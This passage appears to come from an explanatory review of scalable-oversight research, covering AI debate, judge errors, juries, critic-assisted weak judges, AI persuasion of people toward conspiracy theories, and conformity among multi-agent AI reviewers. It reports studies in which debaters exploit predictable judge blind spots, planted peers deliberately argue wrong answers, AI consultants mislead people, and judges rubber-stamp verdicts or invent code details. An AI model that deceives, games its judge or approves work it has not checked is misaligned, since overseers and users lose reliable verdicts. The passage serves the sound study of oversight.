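*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to allow for the judge's errors without knowing where they are. Bob, who challenges Alice's argument, may mark up to a fraction ε of the possible questions as ones the judge gets wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob answers it himself. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument holds up no matter which fraction ε of the questions the judge gets wrong.

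If Bob may rewrite 1% of the refund list, or ten entries, Alice can no longer defend the claim that the total is exactly $51,200, since a single rewritten entry would refute it. But if no refund can exceed $500, ten entries can add at most $5,000, so she can still defend the claim that the total is under $60,000. As with prover-estimator debate, gaining safety means that some true claims lose.

Whether a 1% error rate is safe depends on which questions it is measured over. If it covers all the questions people normally answer, the refund list is a negligible part of them, and Bob could rewrite every entry without exceeding 1%. Trained debaters might also steer nearly every debate toward the 1% of ordinary questions that people get wrong. UK AISI acknowledges this problem and leaves it open. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The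 reply was that more careful and expensive human judgments could help. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, which would set ε by what is practical instead of by what is safe.

A jury could also replace the judge. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for solutions to this kind of exploitation, and Liu and colleagues cite it among work on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

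A jury can be very effective if its members have different blind spots. Suppose that each juror would misjudge 1% of the refunds, independently of the others. With one juror, the list almost certainly contains an entry that Alice can exploit. With more jurors, she needs an entry that a majority would misjudge, and the chance that the list contains one is 26% with three jurors and 1% with five. But Alice can look for a longer argument. A list of a million entries would almost certainly contain one that a majority of five would misjudge, and it would take nine jurors to bring the chance back down to about 1%.

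Shared blind spots limit how much a larger jury helps. If just a tenth of each juror's blind spots are common to all of them, there is a 64% chance that the list of 1,024 contains an entry that falls in a shared blind spot, however large the jury. AI judges share far too many errors for a panel to be safe from a debater that can search for those errors. *When consensus acquits* makes a related point about courts, where another vote to convict need not strengthen the case if somebody can capture the judges together.

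The table assumes skilled debaters and, except where it mentions errors, a judge who weighs the evidence correctly.

| Condition | Position of the truth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One checkable fact refutes the falsehood, and the opponent can find it | Advantage | The judge needs to check only that fact |
| Each debater can state every relevant fact | Advantage | The honest side can reveal everything by itself |
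| The argument is stable and the prover knows all its parts | Advantage in prover-estimator debate | The estimator can deny the conclusion only by badly misjudging some part |
| The judge's errors are rare and random | Advantage | Repeated rulings correct them |
| Each new fact reverses the conclusion | None | Whoever speaks last wins |
| A long argument may contain one flaw that nobody can locate | None in recursive debate | True and false arguments look almost the same to the judge |
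| The truth takes more facts to establish than the debate allows | Disadvantage | The false side only has to withhold them |
| Objections take less time to raise than to answer | Disadvantage if the false side is objecting | The judge runs out of patience first |
| The only argument for the truth is unstable | Disadvantage in prover-estimator debate | Small doubts about each part are enough to defeat it |
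| The judge has blind spots that a debater can predict | Disadvantage | The false side can place its error where the judge will accept it |
| A jury's members have different blind spots | Advantage if the jury is large enough for the length of the argument | Few errors would fool a majority |
| A jury's members share blind spots | Disadvantage | Adding jurors does not remove them |

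## Whether a judge follows the true argument or the persuasive one

Even when the argument for the true answer is stronger, the judge has to recognize that it is. To measure how often judges do, experimenters have people or AIs argue about questions with known answers and count the correct verdicts.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges hard reading-comprehension questions and arguments for competing answers, but neither one nor two turns of debate made the judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from the judge, so that the debaters knew things the judge did not. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but only when the debaters were people rather than AIs.

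Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) succeeded with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story of several thousand words and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the arguments, but software marked every quotation that really appeared in the story.

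People chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% after hearing a lone consultant and 88% after a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer improved more than its opponent, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. People misjudged debates most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

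These results depend on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

In a small experiment in 2026, letting the judge check a few facts made it side with the dishonest debater more often. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, debated 106 questions about invented countries. The judge could put a few yes-or-no questions to a fact-checking model that had the full descriptions. When a third copy of Llama was the judge, it sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates with no checks, 9.4% with two checks and 5.3% with five. For a much smaller judge, the rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

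Most of the larger judge's new mistakes arose because the fact-checker wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, when asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute", the fact-checker answered no because the text confirmed the payment but did not mention a dispute. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took it as support for the whole case. Reviewer C would make the same mistake if it confirmed that the main refund page has a permission check and then approved the change. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the danger came from making only a few checks.

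When the judge cannot read the passage containing the evidence, debate may help mainly by conveying that evidence. Elasky and colleagues point out in their review of this work that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden from them, and found that debate had little or no advantage over consultancy.

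### A critic and an answer in plain view

Elasky and colleagues studied a situation closer to code review, where the judge sees the problem and a proposed answer and only has to decide whether the answer is right. One AI, the proposer, solves the problem. A critic of the same strength reads the solution and states whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, writing at the same time, before a weaker judge decides.

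In Elasky and colleagues' setup, neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and both can win. One reader objected that this was elaborate grading rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agree that it isn't adversarial, so their results are about the value of a critic and don't test whether a debater that deliberately argues for a wrong answer would lose.

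The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition math problems. For comparison, judges also saw answers with no argument, with only the proposer's defense (called consultancy), or with only the critic's first statement.

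Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything, because most of the answers were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore use a score called macro-F1. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and average the two results. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%. It scores 75.6% on the label "correct" and zero on "incorrect".

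The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer alone | Proposer's defense | Critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
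| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Full debate clearly beat the proposer's defense in five of the eight rows, with gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in plain accuracy. The mathematics rows overstate debate's benefit, because all three judges did worse after hearing only the proposer than after seeing the bare answer. Compared with the bare answer, debate raised accuracy by about five points for the larger Qwen pair, made no real difference for gpt-oss, and lowered accuracy by five points for the smaller Qwen pair.

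On code and puzzles, debate helped mainly by making judges approve wrong answers less often, the error that matters most for a persuasion cascade. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved an answer in 18.3% of cases after a lone defense and in 8.3% after a debate. It almost never rejected a right answer in either condition.

### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues say two conditions explain the successes and failures on code and puzzles. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

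In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critics classified answers about as well as their judges. gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and judges that heard its arguments came within three points of its score.

Results with a different judge support the first condition. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's code debates to Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 80.1% when it saw only the answers, compared with 66.1% for the original judge. After a full debate, both judges scored about 83%. The new judge could already spot wrong answers, so it had less to learn from a critic, and debate's advantage over hearing only the proposer shrank from 14 percentage points to 3.3. That advantage also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler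 prompt made the original judge more accurate when it heard only the proposer, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points.

For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations and noted whether each judge had worked anything out for itself. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done so 82% of the time after a lone defense but only 31% after a debate. The judges in the three successful pairings had done so at least 91% of the time with a critic present.

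One programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program given as the answer accepted any total of n or more. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw only the answer, it traced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic stated the true minimum, the judge made up its own test with three nodes and a total of 3. It found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the answer.

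gpt-oss-20B failed at an easier check. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table stating that the program treats zero as a special case and prints 1. No such line exists in the program, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. It is as if Reviewer B had named the old refund route and Reviewer C had answered, without opening the file, that the route was blocked.

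Because both conditions failed together, these pairings cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The follow-up also raises doubts about how much even the successful judges were checking. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify the answer itself.

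The drop overstates the critic's influence, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, which judges would find hard anyway. Still, the high rates of checking came only from correct verdicts. On the puzzles, judges who approved a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and tested it only on the proposer's own examples, so a judge can do a lot of visible work and still be misled by the proposer.

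If judges mostly adopt the critic's opinion, they also adopt its mistakes. On code and puzzles, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases and objected to a right one in 1% to 11%. So a weaker judge more often saw two stronger AIs agree on an error than saw a critic object to a correct answer. The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors.

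### Why rebuttals changed little

In the three successful code and puzzle pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

A specific objection already gives the judge enough to run a test. Once the judge knows the smallest possible total for the tree, it can check the answer against it, and nothing the proposer says will change the result. If a judge doesn't test objections, more rounds only add opinions. After reading the rebuttals, Qwen3-4B switched 104 of its 988 code verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but its error rate barely changed.

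Rebuttals did not reliably correct critics either. One critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and therefore objected to it. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

Adding more argument from the proposer's side did not replace a critic. On code, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. The second consultant did not clearly help the judge in the larger Qwen pair, and it made the judge in the smaller pair worse.

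Later turns matter far more in the halving game, where the claim starts out too large for the judge to check. In these experiments, the judge could examine the whole answer, and the rules did not require anyone to narrow a claim. Rebuttals might matter more when the work is too long for the judge to read. They might also matter during training, which the experiments did not cover.

### How far behind the judge can be

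A critic helps most when it is much better than the judge, but a judge that is too weak cannot use the help. The judge must be able to carry out a check, and the weaker judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, yet scored 90.6% as a judge after a debate.

In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the capability gap in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. They measured the gap with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given gap. But that chance fell in all four games as the overseen AI became stronger.

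Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters improve verdicts does not necessarily conflict with this, because in their experiment both debaters improved together and software checked the quotations for the judge. They also found that stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill, which fits the result that a wider gap makes oversight harder.

### When nobody argues back

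Khan and colleagues' consultants became more misleading as they became more persuasive. Experiments on conspiracy theories show how strong one-sided persuasion can be. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. The first three experiments, released in January 2026, had 2,724 participants and used GPT-4o.

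With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The gap between the two effects was not statistically significant for either version. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for the truth had no significant advantage on average. However, arguing against a theory produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

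People could not tell from the conversation that the AI was misleading them. They rated its arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than its arguments against, and saw both versions as about equally unbiased. A judge who relies on how good a single argument seems would have little protection against being misled.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, less than before, while its arguments against them remained about as effective. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it complied, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, because it could choose true claims that supported the wrong conclusion, as the debaters could in Kovařík and Carey's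 model.

The effect also varied by model. In a fourth experiment, when GPT-5.2 was supposed to support the conspiracy, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

In the first experiment, a correction reversed the damage. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy were told that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This suggests that an opponent in a debate could do a lot of good, but in a debate no experimenter tells the judge which side was lying.

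A judge that hears both a true answer and a false one may still choose the false one if it is argued more forcefully. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one copy of a small open model explained a true answer neutrally, while another defended a false answer with complete confidence. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy then chose between the answers and rated its confidence in its choice.

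Judges built on all five models sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. They made the fewest confident mistakes when each statement was limited to about 90 to 120 words. Longer statements made some of the models, but not all, more prone to such mistakes. The honest side was instructed not to persuade, so Agarwal and Khanna's results do not show how it would have done if it had argued as forcefully as its opponent. The results are more relevant to a review chain, where one reviewer may sound certain and a doubtful colleague may simply state the facts.

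### Judges and debaters with opinions of their own

The people in the conspiracy experiments were undecided, but for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, or one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

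Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a lone consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. A consultant who was right changed the minds of mistaken judges in 74.7% of sessions, while one who was wrong changed the minds of correct judges in 50.7%. Being right therefore gave consultants some advantage even without an opponent.

People with mainstream views were easier to mislead. When they started out right, a wrong consultant changed their minds in 60.5% of sessions, compared with 39.1% for skeptics. They also benefited more from hearing an opponent, and were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Skeptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate, which could easily be chance. Debate may therefore be least reliable for people whose general beliefs are wrong, as the 2026 comparison of human and AI judges also suggests.

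Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges descriptions of the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for the same model without a description.

An AI that argues for a wrong answer may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether belief makes an AI more convincing. They asked four models moral and political questions with no agreed answer, and treated an answer as a belief if the model kept to it over five attempts and when the wording changed. The models then argued both sides of the 145 remaining questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

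All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments from the same model, it rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so an argument can evidently look better on its own and still lose the debate. When the models could choose a side and knew the judge's likely opinion, they often argued for that opinion instead of their own.

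Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could explain some of this advantage. When a question was repeated, the judge chose the same side 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. If AIs tend to share opinions, a debater arguing for its own belief will often be arguing for the judge's belief too.

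Because the experiment had no correct answers, it cannot show whether a judge is more likely to reach the truth when AIs argue for what they believe. If sincere arguments were more persuasive, that would protect a judge from deliberate lies, but it would also help an AI that is sincerely mistaken. If Reviewer A really believes that the deleted permission check was redundant, its argument has the advantage of being sincere, and Reviewer C may already be inclined to agree.

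## Whether AIs give up correct answers after reading one another

In cooperative discussion, each AI gives an answer before reading the others' answers. After reading them, it can correct a wrong answer or give up a right one, and the other AIs read its decision in the next round.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that groups of AI models often answered less accurately after discussion, even though no model was trying to mislead the others. The paper tested ten groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which differ widely in ability. It compared each group's majority vote before discussion with its majority vote after two rounds. All ten groups lost accuracy on common-sense questions. Across common-sense, general knowledge and school mathematics questions, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons and rose in nine.

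When two copies of Llama were grouped with one copy of Mistral, the weakest model, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 8.2 percentage points on every task, even though the stronger model was in the majority. Mistral was not the only cause, since accuracy also fell by 3.4 to 4.4 points in groups of three copies of Llama. With two copies of GPT-4o mini and one of Mistral, it fell by at most 2.2 points, which could be chance.

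When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer if neither of the others shared it, and agents that held out in the first round gave in more readily in the second. Promising the agents a reward for correct answers did not help, and in many cases they abandoned right answers more often than they had without it.

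These comparisons leave out one possibility. An agent that faces the same question twice may change its answer without any peers.

### How often AIs change their minds alone

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The copies disagreed on 1,040 multiple-choice exam questions. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasons.

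The copies changed 37% of their answers when rethinking alone, 47% when they could see the others' answers, and 51% when they could also see the others' reasons. More than half of the copies that changed after seeing peers' answers also changed when they were alone, though not always to the same answer. To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked only at copies that had kept their answer when rethinking alone. Of these, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers.

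The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, a plain request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 16.7%. If a review tool asks Reviewer B to reconsider, B may well change its verdict even if Reviewer A's note didn't persuade it.

### Minds made up before the reasoning starts

Batra and colleagues made this comparison in a much larger experiment. They used 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and whether to comply with sensitive requests. A reference answer existed for 1,700 of the questions. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, while a control group reconsidered it without peers. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, all small enough for the experimenters to examine internally.

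When agents had to answer before writing any reasoning, those that had read their peers were more likely than the control group to give the answer they later switched to. The gap was 43 percentage points for Qwen, 36 for Gemma and 17 for Llama.

The delay itself does not explain the gap, because replacing the agent's reasoning with meaningless filler left the gap intact. But the gap nearly closed when Batra and colleagues inserted the model's reasoning about a different question, largely because the forced answers of agents without peers then matched their later answers far more often. The forced answer is evidently sensitive to the text inserted before it.

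An agent that decides early may still be responding to an argument, because it has already read its peers' reasons. Those reasons swayed the agents more than the bare answers did. For Qwen, a peer's answer alone multiplied the odds that the agent would choose that answer over its own by about 1.8, while the peer's reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. Reviewer B could have found A's explanation convincing while reading it. An overseer who reads B's analysis would then learn little about whether B had checked the code.

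The agents were also influenced by who they were told had written a text. Batra and colleagues described a peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. In a separate test, they presented a peer's text as the reader's own. The table gives the effect on the odds that the reader would choose the answer in the text, so 2 means the odds doubled.

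| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong track record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of a member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Reader's own text instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

All three models gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description. Preferring track record to status is sensible if the stated record is true, but the agents had only the description to judge by. Even a reviewer with an excellent record is sometimes wrong. If Reviewer A has been right about the last hundred changes, the others will be least inclined to question its mistake about the refund function.

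### More agreement, hardly more accuracy

After three rounds of discussion, the majority answer among Qwen agents was right 89.2% of the time, up from 88.0% in a vote on their first answers. Gemma also gained 1.2 points. Llama gained half a point, which could be chance, and its accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. These figures cover only the questions on which software could read every agent's answer. Including the other questions would have made the gain look like about three points, because unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common in the first round.

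Unanimous errors increased much more than accuracy did. Qwen groups were unanimously wrong on 9.8% of questions, compared with 6.6% in the control group, and Llama groups on 19.2%, compared with 11.8%. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on that same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

Batra and colleagues let some groups continue for twelve rounds. Of the groups that had disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% in the control group. The three members of each group were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that had rethought alone. On questions with a reference answer, 40% to 57% of these groups agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 9% to 21% without communication. Those percentages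 are rough because they rest on about 45 groups per model.

### Who persuades whom

Batra and colleagues' agents were copies of one model, so no agent in a group was more capable or harder to sway than the others. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven open models that ranged in size from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models labeled short texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or literal, and answered common-sense yes-or-no questions. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation next to its own and then answered again.

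Laustsen and colleagues scored each speaker's influence on a reader from 0, if the speaker had no effect, to 1, if the reader always switched. Most pairs scored above 0.5. The scores depended more on the reader than on the speaker. Models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 as readers and 0.10 as speakers.

Across models and tasks, the models that were most consistent when working alone tended to be the easiest to sway. Gemma 3 27B, working alone, nearly always gave the same text the same sarcasm label, but it scored 0.89 for how easily a peer who disagreed could sway it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the least consistent model on sarcasm when working alone, yet it was the hardest to sway on that task, with a score of 0.28, and the most persuasive.

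When large and small models from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the large ones, though a small Qwen had little effect on a large one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a strong reviewer will keep its answer when a weak one disagrees, and would have to test the pair.

Some models are less easily swayed by another model's answer when their own earlier answer is in the prompt. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen2.5 72B's earlier answer from its prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's influence over it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Removing Llama's earlier answer made no difference to Qwen's influence over Llama. With its earlier answer in the prompt, Qwen had often favored its own label more strongly after reading Llama's. This reaction occurred in 7% to 15% of exchanges overall, depending on the task.

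These results come from a single exchange with only two possible labels, and the scores count both good and bad influence. Accuracy improved most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally fell on sentiment, the easiest.

Some apparent deference to a peer may be a reaction to the wrong answer simply appearing in the text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer inserted without any speaker swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it came from one named speaker. Models that gave up a right answer assigned the new wrong one an average probability of 0.92, so an overseer who looks for hesitation would miss most of these errors.

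### Whether peers correct more than they mislead

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, read the answers of six invented peers, and answered again. The peers gave no reasons. In the comparison condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

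When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models gave up a right answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% in the comparison condition. When all six were right, models corrected a wrong answer 51.5% of the time, compared with 32.7%. Unanimous peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points and the rate of helpful ones by 18.8, so by this measure models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

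The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the right answer already led in the mixed group. Making all the peers right added three votes to the leading answer, whereas making them all wrong removed every vote for the right answer and put six on a single alternative. The rates under unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer. Qu and colleagues also point out that models were probably facing harder questions when they started wrong, and that an answer without reasons may raise doubts without helping a model solve the problem.

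Individual models varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5 7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Gemma 2 9B gave up only 18.4% of its right answers but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The models faced harder questions than Asch's participants, who only had to compare the lengths of lines.

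Hao and colleagues found the opposite balance among real peers. In 960 cases, a copy of GPT-4o switched to a peer's answer when it would have kept its own if working alone. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. When at least one peer had the right answer and the levels of support were comparable, helpful switches were 8.75 points more common than harmful ones. Corrections also equaled or outnumbered new errors in tests of other models and question sets, but those differences could be due to chance.

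The problem was that the right answer was often missing. Of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when rethinking alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with it. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A model that tends to follow its peers will improve when most of them are right and get worse when most are wrong, and the questions that most need discussion are often ones that most of the group gets wrong.

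Discussion may also correct individual answers without making the group more accurate. On the disputed questions, the copies of GPT-4o were right 42.2% of the time after rethinking alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' answers and reasons. But over all 4,900 questions, including those on which the copies had agreed from the start, the majority was right 77.35% of the time either way. Compared with rethinking alone, discussion corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more text.

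Attempts to prevent only the harmful changes have not worked. Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect once more after hearing from their peers. This reduced how often models gave up right answers when their peers unanimously backed a wrong one, from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also reduced how often they corrected wrong answers when their peers unanimously backed the right one, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Asking models to reason step by step had a similar drawback. Hao and colleagues urged the copies most likely to follow others to be independent, which suppressed good and bad changes alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The same advice raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they gave it only to the copies in this group that they knew were right, but an overseer who already knew which copies were right would not need the discussion.

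### When a peer is wrong on purpose

Peers who are wrong in a real discussion may be sincere, but some researchers, including Amayuelas and colleagues in 2024, have added participants assigned to defend a wrong answer. Batra and colleagues cite the 2024 work as evidence that such a participant can lower a group's accuracy.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the opinions of five peers and make the final decision, and varied how many of those peers were deliberately wrong. When all five answered honestly, the deciding agent generally did as well as it would have alone, or slightly better. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two deliberately wrong peers but fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen2.5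 7B, the smallest model, began to fall with just one wrong peer.

Here, Qwen2.5 14B misled the deciding agent more than Qwen2.5 7B did, whereas the capability of the wrong peers made no difference in most of Laustsen and colleagues' pairings. The tasks may explain this difference, because labeling a sentence as sarcastic takes little argument, while a wrong answer to an exam question needs a plausible justification.

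One wrong peer out of five was therefore rarely enough to sway the deciding agent, which is some reassurance about Reviewer A. But Ko and colleagues' honest peers wrote their opinions without reading the wrong ones, so no persuasion cascade could occur among them. In a real discussion, a wrong participant who persuaded two of the other four would have created the majority at which accuracy collapsed. The deciding agent also had no earlier answer of its own, and Laustsen and colleagues' results suggest that this makes some models easier to sway.

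A peer has far more influence when no other peer is there to contradict it. In another of Hao and colleagues' tests, the prompt showed a model a right answer, presented as the model's own, and a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when the peer gave no reasons, and in 87% when the peer gave a plausible but mistaken explanation. These rates are high partly because the experimenters chose questions on which discussion had already seemed to mislead GPT-4o. Given the same wrong answers and explanations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer in 37% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 54%.

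### When a minority turns the group around

Defenders of discussion can reply that a group that never changed its mind could not correct itself. Batra and colleagues' groups did sometimes reverse a wrong majority. Among groups that began split two to one and ended unanimously right, 24% of the Qwen groups, 36% of the Llama groups and 18% of the Gemma groups had started with a wrong majority. In all of those cases, a majority vote without discussion would have produced the wrong answer.

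However, minorities usually lost. The answer with two supporters prevailed in 73% to 83% of the groups that reached unanimity from such a split, counting both right and wrong answers. Hao and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o chose the right answer depending on how many of its four peers were right. It did so 5.6% of the time when none were right, 14.0% when one was, and 61.2% when two were.

Even a dissenter who fails to win over the group may help other agents resist it. Kumarappan and Mujoo, whose work Batra and colleagues cite, found that a single correct dissenter can sharply reduce how often agents give in to the group.

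*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* offers the best case for discussion, because its logic puzzles let agents expose one another's mistakes. Each puzzle has four to nine players. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role from what the players say. In one puzzle, Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth. If an agent decides that all three are knights, any other agent can point out that Olivia's statement would then be false, and the rest can check this themselves. Reviewer B would have the same advantage if it could name the old refund route.

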